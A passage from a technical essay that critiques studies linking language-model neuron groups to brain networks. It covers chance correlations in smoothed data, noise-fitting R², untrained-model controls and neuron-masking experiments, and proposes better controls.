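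Smoothing also doubles the typical chance correlation, from 0.06 to about 0.12, as we estimated earlier. The estimate comes from the variance of the correlation between two unrelated curves with n values each, which is approximately

Var(r) ≈ (1/n) Σₖ ρ(k)²

where ρ(k) is the correlation of a curve with itself shifted by k volumes, and the sum includes shifts in both directions. For independent values, only ρ(0) = 1 counts. For smoothed noise the sum is about 3.6, so 270 volumes are worth only about 75 independent ones.

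This assumes that the activations were pure noise before the convolution. If they drift, chance correlations can be much larger. The extreme case is a random walk, where each value is the previous one plus a random step. Two unrelated random walks typically have a correlation of about 0.5, positive or negative, and a longer recording doesn't reduce it. This problem is well known in economics, where prices and incomes drift. Gonzalo and Pitarakis (2020), in *Spurious Relationships in High Dimensional Systems with Strong or Mild Persistence*, warn that it also affects principal component analysis of many series.

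### Waves that no neuron contains

Factorizing smooth curves can produce patterns that aren't in any of them. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) give the clearest calculation in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*. They worked out what PCA gives for random walks in order to interpret the neat curves that appear when people apply PCA to a network's parameters during training.

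Write the walks as a matrix X with a row for each step and a column for each dimension. Subtracting each row from the next leaves only the random steps R, so

SX = R

where S has 1 on the diagonal and −1 just below it. With many more columns than rows, the randomness in R averages out, and XXᵀ approaches (SᵀS)⁻¹ up to a constant. This matrix is the same whatever the individual steps were. Its eigenvectors, which are the time courses that PCA finds, approach cosine waves, and the k-th wave accounts for a share of

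6 / (π²k²)

of the variance. That is 61% for the first wave, 95% for the first 12 together and 99% for the first 66. In a simulation with 1,000 steps and 10,000 dimensions, the components matched the predicted waves closely.

The matrix for Llama 3-8B has 270 rows and 131,072 columns. For a matrix of this shape, 64 waves would account for about 99% of the variance even if every neuron drifted at random and independently of the others. Someone who looked only at the fit would then wrongly conclude that the neurons share a small number of patterns.

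Neurons don't have to drift for this to happen. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Maxwell Shinn applied PCA to smooth data, including brief signals that occur at different times, and the components oscillated although the signals didn't. A neuron's response to one word of a story becomes such a signal after the convolution. Dyer and Kording discuss Shinn's result in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023) and add that very different datasets can have similar components, so it is hard to tell from a component where it came from.

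Dictionary learning doesn't require orthogonal atoms, so its atoms don't have to be clean cosines. Dyer and Kording think dropping this requirement can give more natural descriptions when the assumptions that replace it suit the data. But 64 atoms that fit smooth curves well have to cover mostly the same slow waves, whatever the individual atoms' shapes. A sparsity penalty then selects one way of dividing up these waves, even if the data contain no true division.

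### How well noise fits noise

The same problem affects the fit to the brain. Suppose we replace the 64 atoms with random noise and use ordinary least squares to fit them to a voxel that is also random noise. A time course of 270 values is a point in 270 dimensions, and the 64 atoms span 64 of them. Noise has no preferred direction, so on average the regression captures

R² ≈ 64 / 270 = 0.24

of the variance, although nothing is related to anything.

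Smoothing raises this figure considerably, because it leaves the atoms and the voxel made up mostly of the same slow waves. The sparsity penalty lowers it by dropping weakly correlated atoms and shrinking the other coefficients. The approximate values below assume Sun and colleagues' penalty for voxels, λ = 0.08, in the version of the objective that includes the factor ½, with atoms and voxels of length 1.

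| | Least squares | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Unsmoothed noise | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Noise convolved with the blood-response curve | 0.7 | 0.4 |

So a voxel could have an R² of 0.4 with atoms made of smoothed noise. Real voxels also contain scanner noise that isn't smooth, which lowers R². For example, if half of a voxel's variance were unsmoothed noise, least squares would give an R² of about 0.47 instead of 0.7.

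Testing on held-out data would remove most of this problem, because a fit to noise doesn't carry over to new recordings. But Sun and colleagues fitted and scored their encoding models on the same volumes, and Ren and colleagues don't describe using held-out data. With 128 atoms and a single four-minute clip of 240 volumes, least squares would give an R² of about 128/240, or 0.53, on unsmoothed noise, so the median voxel R² of 0.6 to 0.7 that Ren and colleagues report isn't very informative. The R² for noise would be lower if they joined the clips into longer recordings.

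Sun and colleagues argue that their encoding models are reliable because the R² values and their distribution over the brain resemble those in earlier studies. The distribution is decent evidence, since noise in the atoms wouldn't by itself favor the temporal lobes. But the similar size of the R² values isn't, because scores on fitting data and held-out data measure different things. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, had an average held-out score of only 0.03 in language regions.

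### What 59 listeners can establish

Both dictionary-learning studies use a t-test across people to decide which voxels belong to an atom's map. This test should filter out noise that varies from brain to brain, but it may not catch chance matches, because all 59 people heard the same story and the researchers used the same atoms for each of them.

Suppose a share s of a voxel's variance is a response to the story that all listeners have in common, and the rest differs from person to person. An atom made of noise will have some chance correlation with the common response, say 0.1. Since the response is the same in everyone, that chance correlation is the same in everyone too. The t-test then finds a small but consistent effect. If we use simple correlations as the coefficients, the t-values of noise atoms have a standard deviation of about

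√(1 + 59 s / (1 − s))

where a valid test would have 1. With s = 0.1 this is 2.7, and about 47% of noise atoms would have a t beyond 2 or −2, compared with 5% in a valid test. With s = 0.3 it is 70%. Adding listeners makes the problem worse, and correcting for the number of voxels doesn't solve it, because the correction assumes that the individual tests are valid.

A consistent coefficient means the voxel responds to the story similarly across people, but the test can't show that an atom fits this response better than an arbitrary smooth curve would.

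Even an atom that really does follow the story may not reflect anything specific to the model. If a brain region responds to speech, the number of words per volume would pass the same test, and that count doesn't require a language model. The similar frequencies of brain networks in BERT and the three Llama models are equally consistent with this explanation and with a shared brain-like organization.

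### Sentence length, position and word rate

Other researchers have measured how much of the match between models and brains comes from simple properties of the text. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed three datasets from a 2021 study by Martin Schrimpf and colleagues. That study found that GPT2-XL accounted for all the brain activity that could be predicted in one dataset, and that even untrained models did well.

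In this dataset, people read short passages while the scanner took one image per sentence. Schrimpf and colleagues had split the sentences at random into training and test sets, so a test sentence often had neighbours from its own passage in the training set. Brain signals change slowly, so the responses to those neighbours partly reveal the response to the test sentence. *Open reviews* (2025), in a review of later work by the same group, explains that this happens with almost any data recorded over time. In the smoothed recordings of "Shapes", for instance, neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.88, and holding out single volumes at random would leave many of them next to a training volume.

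To measure the effect, Feghhi and colleagues built a model with no information about language. It gives each sentence a curve that peaks at that sentence, falls off over its neighbours in the same passage, and is zero elsewhere. With the random split, this model predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL. It also accounted for 82% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 63% in the other. Holding out whole passages instead reversed the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers, moving the middle layers from worst to best.

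An untrained GPT2-XL still had some predictive power on held-out passages, but sentence length and position in the passage accounted for 98% of it in the first experiment and 100% in the second. The activations reflected sentence length because the first layer's nonlinearity gives them a positive average and the researchers summed them over the tokens in each sentence, so longer sentences had larger totals. GPT-2 also adds a vector for each position, so sentences at similar positions have similar activations even with random weights.

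Sun and colleagues averaged over tokens, so sentence length can't affect their time courses in this way, but token position can. BERT has position vectors like GPT-2's. Llama models don't, but each token can attend to a longer context than the previous token could, which could also affect the activations.

For the trained GPT2-XL, length, position and a fixed vector for each word accounted for 81% and 90% of the explained variance. Adding word senses and sentence structure raised these figures to 90% and 98%. So the trained model captures something about context, but this makes up a small part of its score. In the third dataset, which is the closest to Sun and colleagues' because people listened to stories, GPT2-XL did no better than chance on stories it hadn't been fitted to. With only five listeners, this doesn't show that prediction is impossible, and Feghhi and colleagues say that more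 data from each person could give models a bigger advantage over simple features.

Hadidi, Feghhi and Song extended the analysis to more models and datasets in *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*. Position and word rate performed about as well as trained models on these datasets and fully accounted for the performance of untrained ones. They also found that the way researchers extract activations can favor some types of model over others. They note that many studies avoid these mistakes, so the results aren't a reason to dismiss all comparisons between models and brains.

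Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found that the correlation with brain activity is specific to models trained on human language. The correlation holds after dimensionality reduction and under a different similarity measure. Simple properties of the recordings alone would not easily explain why training data matters.

*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports that models predicted brain activity in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French, but neither surprisal nor the dimensionality of the activations explained which layers predicted it best. The paper concludes that the match is real but less informative about shared computation than people have assumed. The match could mostly reflect stable information about words and their meanings.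 If this is right, an atom could match the language network because both follow the words of the story. That would be more interesting than a match due to word rate, but much less interesting than a shared functional organization.

### Patterns in untrained networks

Comparing a model with an untrained copy tests the role of learning directly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on the residual stream of each model and of several versions without learned structure:

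- the model as it was before any training
- the trained model with all weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the original token vectors
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every token's vector, as a control in which even repeated words look different each time.

A larger language model then explained each of 100 features from each autoencoder, based on the texts that activated them. To score an explanation, the researchers marked some tokens in a text and asked the language model whether those tokens activate the feature. In the largest model, explanations of features from the randomized versions scored about as well as those from the trained one, and only the control with noise scored close to chance. Reconstruction quality was also broadly similar. In small models, however, the explanations for the trained version were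 clearly better.

This can happen because a random network gives the same word a similar vector each time, so a feature can respond to "monster" and nothing else, and "responds to the word monster" is an accurate explanation. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activate each feature. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if they represent something more abstract, whereas features in the randomized models responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth.

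The same should happen with time courses. An untrained Llama would turn "Shapes" into 131,072 curves that depend on which words occur when. After averaging and smoothing, dictionary learning would describe these curves with 64 atoms, some of which would probably match brain regions that respond to the same words. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Ren and colleagues report a comparison with an untrained model, so we don't know how much of their results depends on training.

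Still, random networks don't always look like trained ones. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study of chess-playing models, in which sparse autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that language is unusual because its concepts are already sparse in the input, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, needn't be. Gerasimov and colleagues also found hardly any stable features in a GPT-2 with random weights. An untrained network can therefore resemble a trained one on one test but not on another, which is a good reason to run all the tests on it.

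### Agreement within model families

The best evidence that the patterns depend on the model comes from the *FNF* study by Liu and colleagues. All the models received the same ten passages, so if the activity of functional networks came only from the text, unrelated models should agree about as well as related ones. They don't:

| Models | Relation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B and its chat version | Fine-tuned | 0.95 |
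| Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version | Fine-tuned | 0.96 |
| ChatGLM2-6B and ChatGLM3-6B | Same family | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | Same family | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3-8B | Unrelated | 0.38 |
| ChatGLM2-6B and Llama 3-8B | Unrelated | 0.32 |
| Llama 2-7B and Amber | Unrelated | 0.30 |
| Llama 2-7B and OpenLLaMA | Unrelated | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and ChatGLM3-6B | Unrelated | 0.17 |

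Picking the best of 64 × 64 pairs of networks raises the score even for models with nothing in common. If a passage has 300 tokens with independent values, a chance correlation is typically 0.06, the average over ten passages is typically 0.018, and the largest of 4,096 such averages is about 0.07. But if neighbouring tokens have similar values, so that a passage is equivalent to only 30 independent tokens, the largest average is about 0.21. Liu and colleagues don't report a chance level. By these estimates, the lowest scores could be chance, but those above 0.3 probably reflect something in the text that both models respond to.

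A score of 0.95 is far above chance. But Llama 2's chat version started from Llama 2's weights, so most of its neurons still compute nearly the same thing. A network with random weights and a slightly altered copy of it should also get a high score. The result shows that the patterns depend on the weights, but not that the neurons are functionally organized.

A check in the paper's appendix supports this reading. Agreement between Llama 2's chat version and Llemma, a Llama 2 descendant trained on 700 billion more tokens, was 0.87 on Wikipedia passages and 0.74 on random tokens. Random tokens have no sentences, topics or plot, so most of the agreement can't depend on these. But random tokens also contain nothing to understand, so the agreement doesn't require the models to do anything with language.

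The low scores between families may also have a technical cause. The method correlates two curves token by token, but different families usually split a text into different tokens. Liu and colleagues don't explain how they line up models with different tokens. If the 200th token is "river" in one model and "flows" in the other, the score will be too low even when the networks respond to the same words.

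They also compared the neurons in 64 networks from Llama 2's chat version with the neurons in the same positions in other models. The average correlation was 0.89 for a Chinese-language descendant of Llama 2 and about zero for Amber and OpenLLaMA. The near-zero values make sense because nothing in training from scratch ties neuron 500 of one model to neuron 500 of another. However, positive and negative correlations cancel in this average, so a value of zero doesn't rule out that both models respond strongly to the same text.

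### Controls that would separate the sources

Four controls would settle most of these questions, and all of them use data and models that are already public.

**Phase shuffling** produces random curves that are as smooth as the real ones. Any time course is a sum of waves of different frequencies, each with a size and a starting point, called its phase. We keep the sizes and randomize the phases, which moves the peaks and dips.

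We can do this in two ways. Giving each neuron its own random phases removes the patterns that neurons share and leaves only the smoothness of each curve. If dictionary learning fits these curves as well as the real ones, with equally sparse coefficients, the good fit is no evidence of groups. Changing the phases in the same way for all neurons instead multiplies X by an orthogonal matrix U. Since

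‖UX − UDA‖ = ‖X − DA‖

the coefficients in A fit exactly as well as before, and the groups stay the same. Only the match with the story and the brain is lost. This version is therefore useless for testing groups but right for testing brain maps. We would repeat the whole analysis, including the t-test, with several hundred shuffled dictionaries, and keep only the voxels where the real atom does better than nearly all of them.

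Randomly reordering the volumes is no substitute, because it destroys the smoothness.

**An untrained copy** of the model shows how much of the patterns comes from the words and the architecture. Heap and colleagues' results suggest using both the model before training and the trained model with randomized weights. In their study, the randomized model was more similar to the trained one, perhaps because it keeps the scale of the weights in each layer. If an untrained Llama gave equally good brain maps and equally clear groups, the original results wouldn't be evidence of anything the model learned.

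**A second story** lets us test whether neurons stay grouped when the text changes. Each atom is specific to one story, so we learn a new dictionary on the second story and check how often two neurons from the same group are grouped together again. The chance level is again about 1.6% for 64 equal groups. An untrained copy is a useful comparison here too, because a random network that responds to the same words in both stories could also keep some of its neurons together.

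The second story also makes a fair test of the brain maps possible. If we keep the neurons' coefficients A from the first story, we can compute the atoms' time courses for the second one by least squares,

D′ = X′Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹

where X′ holds the new recordings. Then we predict the brain's response to the second story using the voxel coefficients from the first. The Narratives collection has 27 stories, so there is no shortage of material. For the groups alone we don't even need brain recordings, and the text can be as long as we like. With 2,700 time points instead of 270, 64 noise regressors would reach an R² of only 0.02.

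**Simple stimulus regressors** show what the atoms add to properties of the story that we can measure without a model, such as word rate, pauses, sentence boundaries, position and loudness. Feghhi and colleagues measure the overlap as

Ω = 1 − (R²(both) − R²(simple)) / R²(model)

with all scores on held-out data. Suppose the atoms alone reach 0.040, the simple regressors 0.030, and both together 0.045. Then Ω = 1 − 0.015/0.040 = 0.63, so the simple regressors account for 63% of what the atoms explain.

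A high percentage wouldn't mean that an atom is an artifact of the processing. Information about where sentences end helps a model predict the next word, so a group of neurons that follows sentence boundaries may well be useful to the model, even if it is unrelated to the language network.

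## Whether removing a group changes what the model does

A group of neurons can reappear in every run and on every text without contributing to the model's predictions. The direct test is to mask the group, or switch it off, and see what changes. Liu and colleagues did this in their 2025 study of key neurons in GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B. They found their groups with independent component analysis (ICA) instead of dictionary learning, but both methods group neurons by their time courses, so the study is a good guide to what masking might do to Sun and colleagues' groups.

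### How often the same networks turn up

Liu and colleagues first checked whether the networks recur. They recorded the feed-forward outputs of every layer while the models processed news articles, Wikipedia entries, mathematics problems and computer code. They joined the recordings of 100 texts from each source and extracted ten networks as templates. Then they ran ICA on another 100 texts per source, one text at a time, and compared the results with the templates.

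They measured the similarity of two networks by intersection over union, the number of neurons in both networks divided by the number in at least one. They counted two networks as a match if this ratio was above 0.2, because such networks look reasonably similar by eye. Two networks of 30 neurons each reach 0.2 when they share ten.

Adding up the matches for all ten templates gives:

| Model | News | Wikipedia | Mathematics | Code |
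|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 294 | 743 | 658 | 1,021 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 178 | 173 | 111 | 186 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 4 | 4 | 9 | 2 |

Each text seems to have yielded ten networks, so each number is out of roughly 1,000 networks. The matches in GPT-2 aren't luck, because two random sets of 30 neurons out of 9,216 would share 0.1 neurons on average. But 1,021 matches from roughly 1,000 networks means some networks matched more than one template, so the templates must overlap.

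In Qwen, two of the ten templates account for 441 of the 648 matches. They also have almost the same counts on three of the four sources (64 and 64, 73 and 70, 55 and 55). They might be two networks that always occur together, or mostly the same neurons found twice.

ChatGLM3 has only 19 matches across all four sources, and five of its templates never recur. Liu and colleagues think larger models divide their functions among more networks, so ten components from a short text are too few to separate them. This explanation is plausible and could be tested using longer texts with more components. For now, the evidence for recurring networks comes mostly from GPT-2, the smallest and oldest of the three models.

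### Masking a few dozen neurons

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2 to sort the articles of AG News, a standard dataset, into four topics. It reached an accuracy of 0.861. They masked one network at a time:

| Network | Neurons masked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 0.854 |
| 2 | 21 | 0.664 |
| 3 | 57 | 0.839 |
| 4 | 29 | 0.844 |
| 5 | 36 | 0.575 |
| 6 | 29 | 0.850 |
| 7 | 15 | 0.848 |
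| 8 | 55 | 0.704 |
| 9 | 15 | 0.675 |
| 10 | 72 | 0.847 |

Networks 1 and 5 are almost the same size, but masking network 5 lowers accuracy by 29 percentage points, while masking network 1 lowers it by less than one. Masking a random 15% of the neurons, about 1,380, left accuracy at 0.849. So the drop in accuracy depends much more on which neurons are masked than on how many.

It is less clear that the damage comes from networks, because the ten networks overlap. Together they have 366 members, but Liu and colleagues report that masking all ten removes less than 2% of GPT-2's neurons, or at most 184. The average masked neuron must therefore belong to about two networks or more. In a later test on the same dataset, ten networks contain 86 different neurons. If these are the same ten, the average neuron in them belongs to more than four.

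Masking networks 2, 5, 8 and 9 separately lowers accuracy by a total of 83 points, but masking all ten networks together lowers it by only 31, barely more than masking network 5 alone. Guessing among four topics would score about 0.25, so accuracy could have fallen much further. The simplest explanation is that networks 2, 5, 8 and 9 share a few important neurons. Masking the 36 neurons of network 5 one at a time would show whether the network matters as a group or only because it contains one or two important neurons.

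Liu and colleagues also masked all ten networks on other tasks. In SST-2, the model classifies a film review as positive or negative. In QNLI, it determines whether a sentence answers a question. In SQuAD, it produces the answer to a question and is scored on how many words overlap with the correct answer.

| Task | GPT-2 | 15% random | Ten networks | Qwen | Ten networks | ChatGLM3 | Ten networks |
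|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.916 | 0.908 | 0.544 | 0.844 | 0.000 | 0.939 | 0.142 |
| QNLI | 0.875 | 0.857 | 0.681 | 0.395 | 0.000 | 0.107 | 0.005 |
| AG News | 0.861 | 0.849 | 0.556 | 0.719 | 0.000 | 0.913 | 0.003 |
| SQuAD | 0.340 | 0.315 | 0.134 | 0.210 | 0.006 | 0.902 | 0.036 |

They report no random control for the two larger models.

### Keeping only the networks

The reverse test masks everything except the networks. Liu and colleagues extracted between 10 and 512 components, kept every neuron that belonged to at least one network, and masked the other feed-forward outputs. These are some of the results for GPT-2, with the number of neurons kept in brackets:

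| Components | AG News | SST-2 | CoLA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.685 (86) | 0.520 (58) | 0.308 (145) | 0.002 (79) |
| 64 | 0.704 (394) | 0.797 (391) | 0.351 (495) | 0.214 (652) |
| 128 | 0.846 (830) | 0.682 (253) | 0.498 (1,221) | 0.331 (945) |
| 256 | 0.860 (1,281) | 0.839 (560) | 0.778 (2,109) | 0.339 (1,262) |
| 512 | 0.861 (1,606) | 0.916 (1,357) | 0.609 (1,409) | 0.340 (1,577) |

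(CoLA asks whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable.)

They conclude that about 10% of the neurons are enough for acceptable performance. This holds on AG News, where 830 neurons, or 9% of the total, were enough. But GPT-2 needed 23% of its neurons to recover its full score on CoLA. The 10% also refers only to feed-forward outputs. The attention blocks stayed intact and still added their outputs to the residual stream.

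More components don't always contain more neurons. On SST-2, 128 components contain fewer neurons than 64 and give a lower accuracy. On CoLA, the same happens from 256 to 512. In six of the eight datasets, ranking the five runs by the number of neurons kept gives the same order as ranking them by score. The other two each have one pair out of order. So the improvement may come from keeping more neurons, whichever networks they belong to. The study doesn't include a comparison with keeping equally many random neurons, which would settle this.

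The larger models recover much more abruptly. ChatGLM3 scores 0.000 on AG News with ten components and 0.904 with 64. Qwen scores 0.120 with 1,876 neurons, 0.006 with 7,423, and 0.728 with 10,274.

In their later pruning paper, Liu and colleagues did compare their networks with other ways of choosing neurons. They removed 20% or 30% of two Llama-based models and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The most useful comparison is with FLAP, a method that scores neurons individually by how much their activation fluctuates. These are the results without the correction term that FLAP normally adds afterwards:

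| Model | Intact | Removed | Networks | FLAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B chat | 11.6 | 20% | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| Llama 2-7B chat | 11.6 | 30% | 29.0 | 29.5 |
| Vicuna-7B | 11.3 | 20% | 16.4 | 16.7 |
| Vicuna-7B | 11.3 | 30% | 26.0 | 24.8 |

With the correction, preserving the networks works slightly better than FLAP at 20%, and FLAP works better at 30%. Both work much better than methods that remove whole layers. But if the networks were the model's units of computation, we might expect preserving them to help more. Liu and colleagues analysed each layer separately, which would have split any network that spans several layers, and they suggest that a global analysis could do better.

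### Lost skills and broken output

Qwen's accuracy of zero is probably the least informative result in the masking study, though it looks like the strongest. SST-2 has two possible answers, so a model that had lost all ability to interpret film reviews could still score around 50% by guessing. A score of zero means that the model almost never produced a recognizable answer, and Liu and colleagues write that the masked models can hardly generate coherent text. Such text doesn't show whether the model could still recognize a positive review.

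Answer format also affects some intact models' scores. ChatGLM3 scores 0.107 on QNLI without masking, although QNLI also has only two possible answers. GPT-2 may have avoided the problem because it was the only model fine-tuned for each task, which could have taught it to answer in a consistent format.

On CoLA, intact Qwen scores 0.6913, and so do Qwen and ChatGLM3 in all eight runs with 64 or more components. A model that always answers "acceptable" would also score 0.6913, because 721 of the 1,043 validation sentences are acceptable. Keeping the networks probably preserved this constant answer, so the matching scores are not evidence about the models' ability to judge grammar.

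We could avoid both problems by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers and taking the most probable as its choice, instead of asking it to write one. A model that has lost a skill would then score at chance, while one that has only lost the ability to follow the answer format could still do well.

### Neurons with unusually large activations

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) raise a more general problem with masking. They cite earlier findings that some outlier neurons have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and that merely storing these activations less precisely can ruin a model. Masking a group that contains such neurons could therefore break the model whatever the group does.

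ICA may well select them. Liu and colleagues describe centering and whitening the recordings, but they don't mention scaling each neuron to the same standard deviation, as they did later for pruning. Whitening gives the components equal variance, not the neurons. For a neuron with the weights a₁ to aₖ,

variance of the neuron = a₁² + a₂² + … + aₖ²

plus whatever the components leave out. A neuron whose activity has the same shape as another's but is 20 times as large gets weights 20 times as large, and a cutoff on the weights will favor it in every network it takes part in. ICA also looks for components far from a normal distribution, and a huge spike at one token is about as far as a curve can get. This would explain why a few neurons seem to appear in so many networks, and perhaps also why the templates recur.

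Random neurons are a poor control for a group with unusually large activations. Suppose that 36 of GPT-2's 9,216 neurons have activations of size 20 and the rest have activations of size 1. The squared activations of the 36 add up to 36 × 400 = 14,400, compared with 9,180 for all the others, so masking the group removes 61% of the total. Masking a random 15% of the neurons removes only about 15% of the total, even though it masks many more neurons.

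The random control is even weaker if removing one neuron causes most of the damage. A random 15% of neurons would miss that neuron 85% of the time. Even with a fresh draw for each of the eight datasets, all eight draws would miss it 27% of the time.

A fair control needs the same number of neurons from the same layers, with activations that have similar averages, standard deviations and largest values. It also needs many draws, because one draw can't show how much the damage varies. If a group contains nearly all the outliers in a layer, no matching neurons exist, but we can leave the outliers out of the group and mask them separately.

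The effect of removing a neuron depends partly on how much its activation changes. If a neuron's activation averages 50 and always stays between 49 and 51, masking it (setting it to zero) changes the activation by about 50, while replacing it with its average changes it by at most 1. Both methods remove any information the neuron carried about the text. Hanna and colleagues add that averages can create combinations of activations that never occur naturally. They prefer to insert activations from a similar prompt with a different answer, as Han and colleagues did in their study of 46 tasks.

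A group may contribute to the model's output even if removing it does no damage. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a language model with a modified feed-forward layer in which one unit distinguished function words from content words. Removing this unit changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a negligible amount. The paper attributes this to redundancy, because training had spread the same information over many units, and recommends removing the whole direction instead. So the six networks that GPT-2 could do without on AG News aren't necessarily idle, since other neurons may have done the same job.

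### Selecting neurons by what they respond to

Other researchers first select neurons for a task and then remove them. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed a method that neuroscientists use to find the language network in a person's brain. They gave 18 models 240 sentences and 240 lists of made-up words, and ranked the units at the output of each layer by a t-test between the two conditions. They classed the top 1% as language-selective.

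The researchers masked these units in ten of the models. With the units masked, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". When the same number of random units were masked instead, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". On three language benchmarks, masking 0.125% of the units had a large effect (0.8 standard deviations), compared with 0.1 for random units.

Hanna and colleagues think outliers could explain this result. Their objection to masking is fair, but selecting units by t-value is less of a problem than they suggest. A t-value divides the difference between two conditions by its uncertainty, so multiplying a unit's activations by 20 doesn't change its t-value. Outlier units can still be selective for sentences, but large activations alone don't put them in the top 1%. The concern about outliers therefore applies more strongly to ICA without normalization.

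Removing a model's language units may impair more than language. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without these units can't understand any task given as text. A person with damage to the language network can often still do arithmetic, but these models might fail at everything. The comparison with random units shows that the selected units are important, but it doesn't show that they are important only for language.

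The same approach gave mixed results for other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for reasoning units by comparing hard and easy arithmetic, and for social units by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Masking the selected units had a specific effect in only three of ten models for reasoning and four of ten for social understanding.

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) repeated this with 11 language models and 5 vision-language models in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, and added the units with the lowest activation as a second control. Masking the selected units did not hurt performance significantly more than masking either control. On a mathematics benchmark, masking the lowest-activation units did significantly more damage than masking the selected ones. Masking the units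 selected for arithmetic also hurt social understanding more than masking the units selected for social understanding.

This could be a problem with signs again. If "lowest" means the most negative difference between the conditions, these units respond strongly in the opposite direction, and the model could rely on them just as much. Either way, the study shows that a group can respond to a task without being especially important for it. The same could easily be true of neurons that follow an atom.

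### Selecting neurons by what they contribute

Han and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated contribution to the right answer, and replacing them did about ten times as much damage within an area as between areas. The breakdown by area and by type of intervention adds something important. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points on other tasks in the same area, followed by the loss in other areas:

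| Area | Six models, alternative values | Qwen2.5-32B, alternative values | Qwen2.5-32B, averages | Qwen2.5-32B, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 / 0.5 | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 / 3.0 | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 / 4.1 | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 / 2.0 | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

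The alternative values belong to a different answer, so they push the model towards a mistake. Replacing the neurons with averages only takes information away, and this costs between 2 and 8 points. The model can therefore do most of these tasks without the selected neurons, although the damage is still clearly concentrated in the right area. (The six-model result for social reasoning isn't statistically significant.)

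The comparison between areas is also a better control than random neurons, because Han and colleagues selected all the groups in the same way and made them the same size. If outliers caused the damage, masking the language neurons should also have hurt arithmetic, but it hardly did. The similarity of the prompts doesn't fully explain the grouping either. Clustering the tasks by the neurons they share reproduced the four areas with a score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while the best measure of similarity in meaning scored 0.39.

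In one example, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band changes after several days in a hot car. When they removed the language neurons, the model reasoned correctly but made grammatical mistakes. Removing the physical-reasoning neurons instead led to wrong conclusions in correct grammar. Removing specialized groups should have these separate effects. In smaller models, by contrast, removing language-selective units produced gibberish.

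Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for ten tasks in five models with two to eight billion parameters. A circuit here is the smallest set of connections that preserves at least 85% of a model's performance on a task. Circuits for different grammar and vocabulary tasks had a median overlap of 0.15, and their overlap with circuits for tasks such as recalling facts was only slightly lower, at 0.11. But a circuit for one grammar or vocabulary task performed better on other grammar and vocabulary tasks than on reasoning or recall. Two circuits can therefore perform similar functions even if they share few connections, so comparing their connections is not enough to determine how similar their functions are.

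### Masking groups from dictionary learning

Neither Sun and colleagues nor Ren and colleagues masked any of their groups. Shafran and colleagues did steer models, but they used features rather than groups with a shared time course. The 2024 study therefore does not show whether the neurons that follow atom 9 jointly affect what the model does.

Han and colleagues' tasks would make a good test. We could record the activations of Llama 3.1 8B's 458,752 hidden neurons at every token of several long texts. After normalizing the time courses, we would learn 64 dictionary atoms from several random starts, with each atom defining a group of neurons. Of the neurons in each group that stay together across runs, we would keep the 459 with the largest absolute coefficients. That is 0.1% of the hidden neurons, the same share Han and colleagues used.

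Removing a small group of neurons is a more informative test than removing a large one, because large removals damage the model whichever neurons are chosen. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), removing the 0.5% of units most relevant to grammar lowered performance by 5.3%, compared with 1.0% for random units. With 5% of the units removed, the figures were 15.2% and 12.7%, so the choice of units made much less difference relative to the total damage. Sun and colleagues' groups contain 1.6% of a Llama model's neurons on average, which may already be too many to distinguish a group's specific effect from general damage.

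We would then replace one group at a time, once with average values and once with values from the alternative prompt, and measure how much the probability of the right answer falls on every task that the intact model can do. General damage shouldn't count as evidence for a group, and a difference of differences removes it. Here are two invented outcomes, with losses in percentage points:

| | Arithmetic | Grammar | Difference |
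|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1, group A | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| Outcome 1, group B | 3 | 10 | −7 |
| Outcome 2, group A | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| Outcome 2, group B | 3 | 2 | 1 |

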